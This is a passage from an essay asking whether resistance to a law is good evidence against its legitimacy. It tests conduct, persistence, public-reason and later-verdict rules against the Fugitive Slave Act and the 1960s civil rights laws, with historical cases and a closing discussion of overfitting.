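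The procedure rule does not use resistance. A system could apply it on the day a law passed, and the result would change the prior rather than the likelihood ratio. Much of the exclusion rule's effect also comes before anyone resists. A designer who adopts either rule relies on the statute book and the voting rolls, and treats protests and refusals as secondary evidence.

The premises in the last row seem easy to accept because almost everyone now accepts them for these three statutes. Most members of the Congress that passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 would have said that enslaved people had no right to a say, that a slaveholder was protecting his property, and that a short hearing was enough because it decided only where a person should go. A system that accepted their premises could have applied all three rules correctly and still given the Act full weight.

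## Separating the cases by how and why people resist

Rules about votes, burdens and hearings depend on a premise about who is entitled to what. A designer who wants to avoid that premise could instead look at how the resisters behaved, what reasons they gave, whether they were sincere and how long they held out. A machine might be able to observe these things without first deciding whether the law was just.

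### Open, peaceful and willing to accept punishment

*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gives the best-known account of principled lawbreaking. Rawls, a philosopher, defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The protester appeals to principles of justice that society shares, and accepts the legal consequences. Rawls thinks that acting openly and peacefully helps to "give bond of one's sincerity", because it is hard to convince others that a breach of law is conscientious.

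A designer could turn this into a *conduct rule*, which treats resistance as evidence against a law only if the resisters act in public, avoid violence and accept the penalty. The rule makes some sense because people who break a law for profit usually do it quietly, so someone who breaks it openly and goes to jail is more likely to have a real grievance.

Rawls did not propose such a rule. He asked when disobedience is justified in a "nearly just" democracy, which the United States of 1850 was not. He also had separate categories for other principled lawbreaking. He called it conscientious refusal when a person declines a direct order without appealing to the public, and conscientious evasion when the person hides the refusal, as in secretly violating a fugitive slave law. He thought refusal could rest on political principle when a law would make someone "the agent of enslaving another".

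Some segregationists would do well under the conduct rule. In June 1963, a year before the Civil Rights Act, Alabama Governor George Wallace stood in a doorway at the state university to stop two Black students from registering, in defiance of a federal court. He had announced his plan, and he stepped aside when a National Guard general under federal orders told him to. Moreton Rolleston, the lawyer who part-owned the Heart of Atlanta Motel, sued two hours after Johnson signed the Act, according to ABA Journal's *December 14, 1964*. The docket in *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States Transcript of Record* lists an injunction against him on 22 July, and the motel took Black guests while he appealed.

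Other resisters would do badly if judged by how and why they resisted. In July 1964, Lester Maddox used a pistol to drive three Black customers away from the Pickrick, his Atlanta restaurant, and he later closed it rather than integrate. The Pickrick Project, a history site at Georgia Tech, lists an FBI assault investigation and a contempt hearing in its timeline.

Opponents of the Fugitive Slave Act were just as varied. Those who hid fugitives had to act secretly, but abolitionist lawyers fought the Act in open court. *Resistance Lawyering*, a history in the California Law Review, describes how John Jolliffe of Cincinnati defended a man named Lewis in 1853. Jolliffe had the federal officials who were holding Lewis arrested, asked for every possible delay and tried to bring in the state courts. On the day of the decision, Lewis slipped out of the crowded courtroom, and he eventually reached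 Canada. The article finds that nearly four in ten people caught in the Act's process ended up free. That is well above the 21% in Wingert's count whom officers did not return, perhaps because the article includes people who escaped or whose supporters bought their freedom.

### Christiana

In 1849 four men escaped from Edward Gorsuch, a Maryland slaveholder, and settled near Christiana, Pennsylvania. Two years later Gorsuch arranged with a federal commissioner in Philadelphia to have them arrested. According to the House Divided Project, members of the city's vigilance committee, which protected fugitives, learned of the plan and warned a group near Christiana led by a Black couple, William and Eliza Parker.

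Gorsuch and his party reached the Parkers' farmhouse just after dawn on 11 September 1851. William Parker refused to let them in, and Eliza Parker blew a horn to call the neighbours. In the fight that followed, Black defenders shot Gorsuch dead and wounded his son. The Parkers and the four men escaped to Canada.

Prosecutors charged 38 men with treason and first tried Castner Hanway, a white miller who had ridden up during the confrontation. In the testimony reprinted in the House Divided Project's *Christiana Treason Trial (1851)*, the deputy marshal, Henry Kline, said that Hanway read the warrants, refused to help and declared that the Black residents had a right to defend themselves. Hanway's lawyers blamed Kline's cowardice for the whole tragedy and urged the jury to disregard him. Another witness remembered Hanway calling "don't shoot, boys". The jury acquitted Hanway in about fifteen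 minutes, and the government dropped its treason cases against the others.

Justice Robert Grier, who presided, had told the jury that the killing was murder but not treason. He saw no proof that the defenders planned to resist the Act in general, or even that they knew about it. He thought they meant only to protect one another from "kidnappers", a word they probably used for slaveholders and federal officers as well as for criminals who stole free people. The vigilance committee's warning suggests that the defenders knew more than the prosecutors could prove. But if Grier was right, a system that searched for opposition that named the Act would miss some of the fiercest resistance of the decade.

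The table applies the conduct rule to both sides.

| Resisters | In public | Without violence | Accepted the legal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Parkers, 1851 | Yes, though in defence of a house rather than as an appeal to the majority | No | No, they fled |
| A household hiding a fugitive | No | Yes | No |
| Jolliffe, 1853 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though his client escaped |
| Wallace, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes, he stepped aside |
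| Rolleston, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maddox, 1964 | Yes | No | No, he closed his restaurant |

Under the rule, the resistance of Wallace and Rolleston counts against federal civil rights policy, while that of the Parkers and the household doesn't count. The rule separates peaceful from violent resisters on each side, but not the Civil Rights Act from the Fugitive Slave Act. If anything, it favours the wrong side, because acting openly is safest for people whose neighbours, police and juries agree with them. Rolleston risked an injunction, whereas for the fugitives in the farmhouse, accepting the legal consequences meant returning to slavery, the wrong they were resisting. Rawls himself allowed that a penalty can be more than a protester should reasonably be ready to accept.

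A designer could remove Wallace from the table by arguing that Rawls was describing citizens who appeal to those in power, and a governor already has power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* lists official disobedience separately, giving the example of cities that refuse to help enforce immigration law. But excluding officials would also exclude the Wisconsin judges who freed Sherman Booth, and Rolleston would still pass.

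### Uncivil disobedience

Many philosophers now think that Rawls's conditions are too strict. John Morreall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described an assault on a slaveholder who was chasing a fugitive as "justifiable violent civil disobedience". Candice Delmas, in her 2018 book *A Duty to Resist*, prefers to call such acts uncivil and defend them anyway. For her, disobedience is uncivil if it is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, helping people escape from slavery was uncivil on this account because it had to be covert and evasive.

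Delmas argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law can also be reasons for breaking it. Some philosophers say we should obey the law because we have a duty to rescue people from serious danger when the risk to ourselves isn't excessive, and a working state keeps everyone safer. An Ohio farmer with a fugitive slave at his door had the same duty to rescue, but fulfilling it meant breaking the law.

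If a designer relaxed the conduct rule to admit the farmer and the Parkers, the rule would also admit Maddox, who was violent and evasive but presumably believed in his cause. Delmas can exclude him because she does not think conviction is enough. Northeastern University's *A Duty to Resist* says that "principle alone does not justify lawbreaking". On her view, the farmer was justified because he was resisting an injustice. That is a good way to judge who acted rightly, but a system can use it only if it already knows the law is unjust, which is what it was trying to learn from the resistance.

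Rawls's full theory has the same difficulty. He would mostly reserve civil disobedience for serious violations of equal basic liberties and blatant denials of opportunity. The Fugitive Slave Act meets that condition and the civil rights laws do not, but a system could apply the condition without observing any resistance.

### Violence and the appearance of agreement

A conduct rule would at least exclude white supremacist violence from the count of resistance. But violence also changes what other people say and do, and excluding the attackers doesn't remove that effect.

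On 21 June 1964, two days after the Senate passed the Civil Rights Act, Klansmen in Neshoba County, Mississippi, murdered the civil rights workers James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner. A deputy sheriff who took part in the plot had jailed the three men earlier that day. In March 1965 Klansmen shot Viola Liuzzo, a white volunteer from Detroit who was driving marchers home after the Selma to Montgomery march. In January 1966 Klansmen firebombed the home of Vernon Dahmer, a Black businessman in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, shortly after he offered to help his neighbours pay the poll tax, and he died of his injuries.

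White Southerners who broke with segregationist norms could also face retaliation. In the summer of 1964 Red Heffner, an insurance agent in McComb, Mississippi, invited two white civil rights workers to his house. Callers threatened the family, his business collapsed, and the Heffners left town within weeks. Anyone in McComb who sympathised with the Civil Rights Act had reason to keep quiet.

Suppose a town has 1,000 white adults, of whom 500 oppose the Act, 300 support it and 200 don't care. If 400 opponents speak up but only 30 supporters dare to, 93% of those who speak up are opponents. A system that reads the town's newspapers and the minutes of its public meetings would find almost complete opposition among white adults, though only half of them oppose the Act. If it also looked for signs of Black support, it would find few, because Black residents risked even more by trying to register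 to vote or eat in a white café than white supporters did by speaking up.

Some evidence suggests that white residents of McComb stayed silent partly out of fear. In November 1964, after a series of bombings and under growing pressure from federal and state authorities, about 650 of them signed a newspaper statement calling for equal treatment under the law and an end to violence. Some signers may have cared mainly about the town's reputation and trade, but few had said anything similar in public that summer.

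Pressure affected Northern conduct too, though it was seldom as severe. Northerners ostracised some of the commissioners who agreed to hear fugitive cases. Wingert found letters in which Boston deputies, asked to arrest a fugitive in January 1851, said they feared for their own safety. Part of what looks like official resistance to the Fugitive Slave Act was therefore fear of the Act's opponents, and a system that corrects for coercion in Mississippi has to correct for it in Massachusetts as well.

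### Reasons the other side could accept

Another amendment would count resistance only if resisters could state their objection in terms their opponents could accept. This draws on Rawls's idea that protesters should appeal to shared principles, and it seems likely to exclude anyone whose real objection was to equality.

The opponents of the Civil Rights Act, however, were good at stating acceptable objections. According to a press report reprinted in GenealogyBank's *On This Day*, Rolleston told the Supreme Court that the involvement of Black people was "purely incidental" to the case and that the real issue was the power of Congress. In *Civil Rights Act*, a speech of 12 June, Senator Russell (1964) complained that the bill would damage local self-government and people's "right to choose their associates". The Montgomery Advertiser, quoted in Alabama Heritage's *The Civil Rights Act of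 1964*, conceded that national morality might demand the bill but called it "a vast surrender of personal freedom". A supporter of the Act could value local government and personal freedom while thinking that equal treatment mattered more.

Abolitionists often gave reasons that slaveholders could not accept. Senator William Seward of New York told the Senate in March 1850 that there was "a higher law than the Constitution", meaning God's law. Hanway's reported remark, that Black people had a right to defend themselves against capture, denied the slaveholder's claim altogether. Hanway's lawyer, Joseph Lewis, was more careful. He told the jury that Pennsylvania had always kept its constitutional bargain with the South, and that catching fugitives was the slaveholders' business. But he warned that "you cannot make active slave catchers of any respectable men in Pennsylvania".

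If the test depends on what opponents would actually accept, slaveholders can veto any objection to slavery itself. An abolitionist's complaint that the Act provided no jury might pass, since slaveholders valued juries too, but the objection that nobody could own another person would fail. The test would therefore give most weight to complaints about the hearing.

The designer could instead ask what free and equal citizens could accept. Hanway's reason would then pass. But a slaveholder denied that the people he claimed as slaves were free and equal citizens, so this version of the test assumes the answer. Rawls later softened his own view, allowing in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that the abolitionists' religious arguments were compatible with public reasoning if they helped to bring about a just society. This is sensible, but a reader in 1850 would have needed to know which society was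 just to apply it.

Stated reasons are also easy to give, and the same politician may give different ones to different audiences. Spartacus Educational's *Richard Russell* quotes the senator promising to resist anything that would bring about "social equality and intermingling and amalgamation of the races". A system that had only his 12 June speech would classify him as a defender of local government.

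Checking whether resisters apply their principles consistently helps a little. *To End All Segregation* recounts that Russell criticised lynching but joined filibusters against anti-lynching bills in 1935 and 1938 because he thought a principle about the federal government was at stake. He invoked that principle for decades, so he probably believed it. Yet he also sponsored the National School Lunch Act of 1946, which gave federal money to local schools. A defender could reply that paying for lunches differs from telling a motel whom to admit. A system would need its own theory of federal power to decide whether Russell was inconsistent, and even a consistent principle can protect an unjust practice.

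### Hidden opinions

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studies *preference falsification*, his term for concealing one's opinions under social pressure. He argues that people deciding what to say in public weigh the outcome they want, the rewards and punishments their words will bring, and the discomfort of lying. If the likely punishment is large enough, they will publicly support something they dislike. This differs from the cascades described earlier, in which people copy others because they don't know what to think.

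Suppose ten shopkeepers privately want to end segregation. One will say so if one other person has, another if two people have, and so on up to the last, who needs ten. Nobody wants to go first, so all ten publicly defend segregation. If a newcomer speaks out against it, the first shopkeeper joins him, then the second, and soon all ten publicly oppose segregation, though their private views haven't changed. Until the newcomer spoke, a count of public statements would have been badly wrong about what the shopkeepers wanted.

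Preference falsification could also have hidden opposition to the Fugitive Slave Act. In 1850, New York merchants who traded with the South were under pressure to support the compromise that included the Act. When a newspaper attacked the silk dealers Bowen & McNamee for refusing, they replied that they were selling their goods and not their principles. More timid merchants may have signed whatever their customers wanted. Correcting for this pressure would help the rule by raising the estimate of Northern opposition, just as correcting for fear in Mississippi would help it by lowering the estimate of Southern opposition to the civil rights laws.

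People may also hide their opposition to a law by complying with it. Wingert describes Levi Davis, a commissioner in Alton, Illinois, who sent Amanda Chavers back to slavery in January 1853. After Davis died in 1897, friends claimed that he had been an abolitionist at heart, had denounced slavery as he read out his decision, and had resigned at once. If they were right, Davis enforced the Fugitive Slave Act despite opposing it. But they were speaking more than thirty years after abolition, when it was more respectable to have been an abolitionist than a slave catcher, so their account may itself be false.

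The number of people hiding their views also matters. Two-thirds of white Southerners had told Gallup that they disapproved of the Civil Rights Act. Even if all the undecided secretly approved, half of white Southerners would have supported the law only if about a quarter of those who said they disapproved were lying. That might have been true in a town like McComb, but it is hard to believe of the whole region. Most of the opposition was probably sincere, but people can sincerely oppose a law and still be wrong.

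A sincerity test can also be unfair to secret resisters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think avoiding detection casts doubt on an objector's sincerity. But the risk people take is a better sign of conviction than whether they act openly. Someone who hid a fugitive risked prison and a ruinous fine, while a white Mississippian who denounced the Civil Rights Act in 1964 risked little.

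### Did Southern businesses want the law?

A common claim is that many Southern business owners privately welcomed the Civil Rights Act because it let them all desegregate together. The economic reasoning is sound. Suppose three neighboring restaurants serve only white customers and each take $1,000 a week. If only one admits Black customers, it gains $200 from them but loses $400 from white customers who go to the other two, so it takes $800. If all three desegregate, the white customers have nowhere else to go, and each restaurant takes $1,100. But if only two desegregate, the third can attract their white customers and take $1,300.

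Each owner earns more by staying segregated whatever the others do, though all three would be better off if they all desegregated. Each owner would be tempted to break a voluntary agreement, but an enforced law would remove that temptation. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described a further, social benefit of the law in *The Regulation of Social Meaning* (1995). Before the Act, white neighbours might think that an owner who served Black customers was greedy or especially fond of Black people. Afterwards, the owner could say that he was only obeying the law.

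Some evidence suggests that owners thought this way. Ivan Allen, the mayor of Atlanta, told a Senate committee in July 1963 that Congress should pass a public accommodations law, and warned that businesses that had already desegregated might resegregate if it didn't. The quick compliance in many Southern cities in 1964 also fits the claim. So does a remark by Rolleston, who admitted after losing his case that integration had not reduced his business, according to WABE's *Heart of Atlanta*.

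This falls well short of showing that most owners wanted the law. Allen was unusual among Southern politicians, and his own city was home to both Rolleston and Maddox. Owners might comply quickly because they feared a lawsuit. Rolleston admitted that his motel didn't suffer, but he kept defending his argument, so he didn't secretly support the law. In Greensboro and elsewhere, owners had agreed to desegregate only after mass protests, which suggests that many needed to be pushed. The claim lacks a count of owners who privately favoured a law before it passed.

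If many business owners publicly resisted the Act but privately supported it, their resistance would be poor evidence against it. Their support would be equally poor evidence that they valued equality, since they may have wanted more customers instead.

### Waiting for resistance to fade

A *persistence rule* would discount a law only if people were still resisting it after, say, five years of enforcement. Its rationale is reasonable. People often object to a change because it is unfamiliar and stop once they have lived with it, while a serious injustice should keep provoking them.

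The rule gives a good result for hotels and restaurants in the larger Southern cities, where most open refusals ended quickly. It does worse for schools. In 1968–69, the fifth school year after the Civil Rights Act passed, about two-thirds of the South's Black pupils still attended schools with no white pupils. The result for the Fugitive Slave Act depends on the waiting period. An observer who checked after two years, when both main parties accepted the Act in the 1852 election, would have thought Northern resistance was fading. By 1855, after the return of Anthony Burns and the rescue of Joshua Glover, it was plainly growing.

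People may stop resisting a law because they have accepted it, or because they have lost. On 18 June 1964, in a speech printed under the heading *Senate's Longest Debate*, Russell called the passage of the Civil Rights Act the end of "the greatest tragedy ever played out in the Senate". Soon afterwards he told Southerners to obey the Act. He had stopped resisting, but there is no reason to think he had changed his mind in a few weeks.

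An unjust law can also look accepted because its opponents were defeated. Between 1900 and 1906, Black residents of more than 25 Southern cities boycotted streetcars to protest new segregation laws. Nearly all the boycotts failed, and people went back to riding in the seats the law assigned them. A persistence rule would have given those segregation laws full weight by about 1911.

Resisters may also change their methods. Southern officials who could no longer keep Black voters off the rolls turned to vote dilution. Maddox gave up his restaurant and became governor of Georgia in 1967. Abolitionists, too, sometimes went to court instead of gathering crowds. Wingert reports that after deputies failed to arrest William Thomas at Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, in 1853, lawyers from Philadelphia helped bring state criminal charges against the deputies. A system that tracked only riots, or only refusals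 to register voters, would wrongly count each change as acceptance.

Fading resistance may be only weak evidence that a law is legitimate. In the earlier example with invented numbers, heavy resistance raised the odds that a law is illegitimate from 0.25 to 1.5. Suppose that such resistance fades within five years for 70% of legitimate laws, because people accept them, and for 50% of illegitimate ones, because the government defeats its opponents. Fading then multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.7, which lowers them to about 1.07, or a probability of 52%. To cancel the effect of the initial resistance, fading would have to be six times as common for legitimate laws as for illegitimate ones. If the government crushed all resistance equally well, the two rates would be the same and fading would be no evidence at all.

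The system has to give the law some weight while it waits. If it discounts the law during that time, resisters get what they want immediately and have a reason to prolong the dispute. In the letter from Birmingham jail, excerpted by Utah Valley University, King told white clergymen that Black Americans had heard the word "Wait" for years, and that it "has almost always meant 'Never.'" A Black child who started school in 1964 would have been about eleven when the five years ended. An error in a system's estimate of values does no harm by itself, but a school board that relied on it could have used it to justify five more years of delay.

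If the system gives the law full weight while it waits, it protects that child. But it would also have treated the Fugitive Slave Act as good evidence of American values until at least 1855, while federal officers were returning people to slavery.

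## Later verdicts as the standard of error

To call a discount an error, a designer must already know which laws were legitimate. The test so far has relied on the present-day judgement that the two civil rights laws were legitimate and the Fugitive Slave Act was not. Almost everyone accepts this, but most white Southerners in 1850 would have been equally confident that the Fugitive Slave Act was legitimate. A designer could look for a firmer standard in later public opinion, in later law, or in a moral argument that doesn't depend on either.

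### What Americans think now

Later opinion seems to favour both civil rights laws, though the evidence is indirect. In a 1999 Gallup poll, Americans ranked the passage of the Civil Rights Act near the top of a list of major twentieth-century events, above the First World War and the moon landing. But a high ranking doesn't show approval, since respondents were rating importance and ranked the Holocaust even higher.

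More recent surveys ask about related attitudes rather than the Act itself. YouGov (2026) found in February that 45% of Americans thought growing racial and ethnic diversity made the country a better place to live, while 17% thought it made it worse. According to CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the public opposes poll taxes and literacy tests, but other surveys show support for voting barriers that affect some groups more than others. Few Americans seem to want the old system back, but that doesn't necessarily mean they approve of the laws that ended it.

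Agreement about the past does not extend to new laws. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 53% of Black Americans and 17% of white Americans said the country needed new civil rights laws to reduce discrimination against Black people.

Some serious writers still object to the 1964 Act. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in *Forbidden Grounds* (1992) that Congress should repeal the ban on discrimination by private employers, because competition for workers would protect them better. South Carolina's textile mills count against his argument, since they hired Black workers in large numbers only from 1965. He could reply that a 1915 state law had required segregation in the mills, so competition had never been properly tested there. In *The Age of Entitlement* (2020), the journalist Christopher Caldwell argued that judges and officials had extended the Act until it became a second constitution at odds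 with the first. Both writers disagree with the majority about how far the government should go in preventing private discrimination, though neither proposes to restore segregation laws. A poll that found 90% approval of the Act wouldn't show that they were wrong.

Later opinion also depends on when it is measured. In Loving v. Virginia (1967) the Supreme Court struck down the bans on interracial marriage that 16 states still had. A year later, only 20% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and 73% disapproved. Approval didn't pass 50% until the 1990s, and it reached 94% in 2021. A designer who checked the rule against public opinion would therefore have judged the same bans legitimate in 1968 and illegitimate in 2021.

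Opinion may also follow the law. Someone who grew up eating in integrated restaurants may approve of the Act because it passed and the government enforced it. If so, later opinion tends to favour whichever side won.

### What the law says now

The later legal verdict on the Fugitive Slave Act is clear. Congress repealed it in June 1864, although most slave states had left the Union and had no members in Congress to object. The two civil rights laws are still in force, but judges and officials have narrowed both.

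The Supreme Court effectively ended preclearance under the Voting Rights Act in 2013 when it rejected the Act's coverage formula. Section 2, the Act's nationwide ban on racial discrimination in voting, then became more important. The Court had required proof of intentional discrimination in City of Mobile v. Bolden (1980), but Congress amended the section in 1982 to cover practices that result in discrimination, whatever the motive. The Court made some claims based on discriminatory results harder to win in Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee (2021).

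In 2022 Louisiana, where about a third of the people are Black, drew a map with one majority-Black congressional district out of six. A federal judge held that the map probably violated Section 2, so the legislature drew a new map with a second majority-Black district, and other voters sued. Six Supreme Court justices struck down the new map in *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Section 2 applies only when the evidence supports "a strong inference" that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Challengers must now offer an alternative map drawn without using race that still meets the state's political goals. They must also show that Black and white voters choose different candidates for reasons other than party loyalty.

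That last requirement is hard to meet in a state where most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans. In a dissent quoted in CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down Louisiana congressional map, narrowing Voting Rights Act*, Justice Elena Kagan called proof of motive "well-nigh impossible" and said the majority had made Section 2 nearly a dead letter. Alito replied in effect that the Fifteenth Amendment prohibits only intentional discrimination, so Congress cannot prohibit more than that when enforcing it.

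Six Southern states then redrew their congressional maps. In WashU's *Callais' impact on voting rights extends beyond 2026 midterms* (2026), the law professor Travis Crum says Republicans failed to make the gains they wanted in four of the six, partly because Black turnout was very high. He warns that one election can't show the ruling's long-term effects. In June the Court also declined to review a decision about the Act's guarantee of help for voters who need it because of a disability or because they cannot read or write. As NPR's *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool* (2026) explains, private citizens in seven states can no longer sue to enforce that guarantee.

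The dispute over the Civil Rights Act is also about intent. An employer might require every applicant to pass a test that has little to do with the job and that many more white than Black applicants pass. Lawyers call the result *disparate impact*. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971) the Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits such requirements unless the employer can justify them, and in 1991 Congress wrote that rule into the statute.

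President Donald Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI rules that December, and the Transportation, Labor and Education departments did the same in June and July 2026. Private citizens have been unable to bring disparate-impact claims under the Title VI rules since Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), so nobody else can take over when an agency stops enforcement, as National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026) points out. Sixty civil rights and education organisations objected to the Education Department's change, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact regulations*.

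Title VII is different because the disparate-impact rule is in the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which gives the executive branch's view, calls the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. In October 2026 the commission asked the White House to review a rule that would withdraw much of that guidance. It also voted 2 to 1 to rescind its guidance on employers' use of criminal records. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, as National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) notes, though employers will probably cite these changes in their defence.

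A designer who used later law as the standard would have trouble reaching a verdict from these developments. The officials who ended disparate-impact enforcement say they are applying the Act to intentional discrimination, as Congress intended, while their critics say they are gutting it. Both sides claim to support the Act. The bans on segregated restaurants and literacy tests remain in force. *Callais* concerned words that Congress added to the Voting Rights Act in 1982, so six justices' narrow reading of them in 2026 would be a strange reason to think less of the law passed in 1965.

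### Reconstruction

The first federal civil rights laws strengthen the case for distrusting later verdicts. Congress passed them during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when Black men in the South first voted and held office. The Enforcement Acts of 1870 and 1871 made it a federal crime to use violence or threats to stop people voting. One of them, the Ku Klux Klan Act, let the president use the army against the Klan and suspend prisoners' right to challenge their detention. The Civil Rights Act of 1875 promised equal access to inns, theatres and public transport.

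White Southerners resisted these laws with far more violence than they used in the 1960s. In October 1871 President Ulysses Grant suspended habeas corpus in nine South Carolina counties because the Klan had overwhelmed the local authorities. On Easter Sunday 1873, white attackers at Colfax, Louisiana, killed an estimated 60 to 150 Black men, many of them after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors won convictions against three of the attackers under the 1870 Act.

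The Supreme Court threw out those convictions in United States v. Cruikshank (1876), partly because it held that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states rather than private citizens. On the same day it struck down two sections of the 1870 Act. In 1883 it struck down the main criminal provision of the Ku Klux Klan Act and the 1875 Act's ban on segregation in inns and theatres. Congress repealed most of the remaining election provisions in 1894.

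Historians then supplied a reason to think the resisters had been right. William Dunning of Columbia University and his students, who dominated the subject in the early twentieth century, described Reconstruction as misrule by corrupt Northerners and by Black voters they considered unfit for power. Judges and politicians learned this version too. In Screws v. United States (1945), three dissenting justices attributed much Reconstruction legislation to vengeance. John F. Kennedy repeated parts of this account in *Profiles in Courage* (1956), seven years before he proposed his own civil rights bill.

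A designer testing the resistance-based rule in 1910 would therefore have concluded that it worked. The rule would have discounted the Reconstruction laws, and the courts, Congress, white opinion and the leading historians would all have supported that result. But the historians had influenced the judges and the public, and all of them had largely ignored what Black Southerners said, so their agreement would have looked like more independent confirmation than it was.

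W. E. B. Du Bois attacked Dunning's account in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), but most white historians didn't abandon it until the 1950s and 1960s. Historians now generally see the laws as a justified attempt to protect citizens from terrorism. In 1967, prosecutors used a surviving provision of the 1870 Act to convict seven men of conspiring against James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner in Mississippi.

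Some critics think the reversal is happening again. Karlan (2026), in *Bang, Bang, Bang*, describes *Callais* as a threat to a pillar of the "Second Reconstruction", a common name for the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Mother Jones' *Because of the Supreme Court, majority-Black voting districts are disappearing* (2026) goes further and claims that the present Court borrowed arguments from the rulings that opened the way to segregation. In both periods, the Court read an amendment narrowly and then held Congress to that reading, but the consequences so far are very different. The rulings of 1876 helped killers go free, and within a generation most Black Southerners could not vote, whereas Black Southerners voted in large numbers in November 2026.

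Defenders of later verdicts could point to Reconstruction, since historians' latest verdict on it is probably the best one. But it is better because Du Bois and the historians who followed him used evidence that Dunning's students had ignored and rejected the assumption that Black people were unfit to govern, not because it came later. That assumption was already false in 1907, and anyone who says so is using a standard other than the date.

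### An argument that was available at the time

Abraham Lincoln wrote such a standard in a private note, probably in 1854. He imagines that A claims a right to enslave B. If the reason is that A has lighter skin, A must accept being enslaved by the first person he meets with lighter skin than his. If the reason is that A is more intelligent, he must accept being enslaved by the first person he meets who is more intelligent than he is. If A says only that enslaving B is in his interest, anyone who could profit from enslaving A would have the same right.

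A slaveholder could escape the argument by saying that he would accept being enslaved by a cleverer man, but few would have meant it. The argument doesn't depend on polls, court rulings or the judgment of later generations, so a reader in the 1850s could have used it to judge the Fugitive Slave Act while commissioners were still holding hearings under it.

Similar reasoning supports the civil rights laws. A white traveller who defended the colour bar would not have accepted a rule that let every motel turn him away for being white, nor would a registrar have accepted a literacy test marked at the discretion of someone who wanted him to fail. The argument is less decisive for Title II because the objection from freedom of association also deserves an answer. A designer should therefore be more confident that discounting the Voting Rights Act is an error than that the same is true of every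 part of the Civil Rights Act.

If a designer can judge the Fugitive Slave Act by argument, they don't need to count the people who resisted it, but they could use their verdict to check whether the rule gives the right answer. They could then apply the rule to laws whose legitimacy argument can't settle. Similarly, a thermometer maker checks each thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, where the temperature is already known, before it is used where the temperature isn't known. The three statutes can fairly be used for such a check, provided that the sample includes enough clear cases and that they resemble the unclear ones.

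### Obedience under threat

All three statutes met heavy resistance, so they mostly test whether using the rule can separate good resisted laws from bad ones. Segregation laws are a different test, because most people obeyed them most of the time.

In 1955, about 17,500 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, rode the city's buses twice a day under a law that made passengers sit by race. They took more than 11 million rides from January through November. Only a handful of arrests for refusing to move are well known from that year. Even if there were 100 refusals, the rate of noncompliance was below one in 100,000 rides. Montgomery's bus segregation law would therefore count as one of the most legitimate laws in the country under the noncompliance version of the rule.

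The passengers had good reasons to obey. City law gave bus drivers police powers to enforce the seating rules. In July 1944 a driver in Durham, North Carolina, shot dead Booker T. Spicely, a Black soldier who had argued with him about moving to the back, and a jury acquitted the driver. Speaking against the system could also be a crime. Under a 1920 Mississippi law, people faced six months in prison for printing or circulating arguments for social equality between the races.

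When Black residents of Montgomery resisted together, most did so lawfully, by staying off the buses for more than a year from 5 December 1955. Because they were not riding, a count of seating violations would have fallen almost to zero during the protest. A system could count the boycott itself as resistance, but only if it already treated staying off a bus as a possible form of protest. Local prosecutors did recognise the boycott as a protest, and charged about 90 people under an old law against boycotts.

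The other two versions of the rule do no better. State and city governments had written the segregation laws, so they did not defy them. As for public opinion, the National Opinion Research Center found in 1942 that 44% of white Americans opposed separate sections for Black passengers on streetcars and buses. If every Black American also opposed them, total opposition was just under 50%, and the rule would have left the laws at full weight. Among white people in the South, where the laws applied, opposition was about 4%.

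These are false negatives, and they were more numerous than the single case of the Fugitive Slave Act suggests. Southern states and cities passed hundreds of segregation laws, covering schools, hospitals, parks and cemeteries, and most met no protest large enough for a national newspaper to report. A rule that relies on resistance to identify bad laws will tend to miss them where the government is best at frightening people.

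### Three laws and many adjustments

A designer can make the rule give the right answer for all three statutes by adding enough conditions. The exclusion and advantage rules both succeed this way. Their success is much weaker evidence than it seems, because a flexible enough rule can fit almost any three cases, a problem statisticians call *overfitting*.

Suppose a designer can choose among three versions of the rule, four reference populations or totals, and three thresholds. That gives him 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 variants, before he adds any conditions about votes, advantages or peaceful conduct. If each variant's classifications are no better than coin tosses, each has a (1/2)^3 = 1/8 chance of getting all three laws right. If the variants are also independent, the probability that at least one of the 36 gets all three right is 1 − (7/8)^36, which is more than 99%.

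Real variants aren't independent. A low threshold and a slightly higher one usually give the same answer, so the true probability is lower. But the two civil rights laws aren't independent either, because Congress passed them 13 months apart, over the objections of many of the same people. A variant that gives the right answer for one will probably give the right answer for the other, so the designer has closer to two cases than three.

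Adding cases quickly reduces the chance that a worthless rule gets a perfect score. If 36 variants each do no better than a coin flip on 12 independent laws, the chance that any of them gets every law right is at most 36 / 2^12, or about 0.9%. A perfect score on 12 laws would therefore be evidence that a rule works better than chance. But even a sound rule would probably get some laws wrong, so the designer needs a test that measures how often the rule fails.

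### A fair test

The first step is to choose the laws before measuring any resistance. A tester could list every federal and state statute from a given period that restricts what people may do, then draw 200 at random. The sample would include laws that nobody remembers. The three famous statutes are famous partly because people resisted them, so a sample of famous laws can't show how often good laws meet no resistance.

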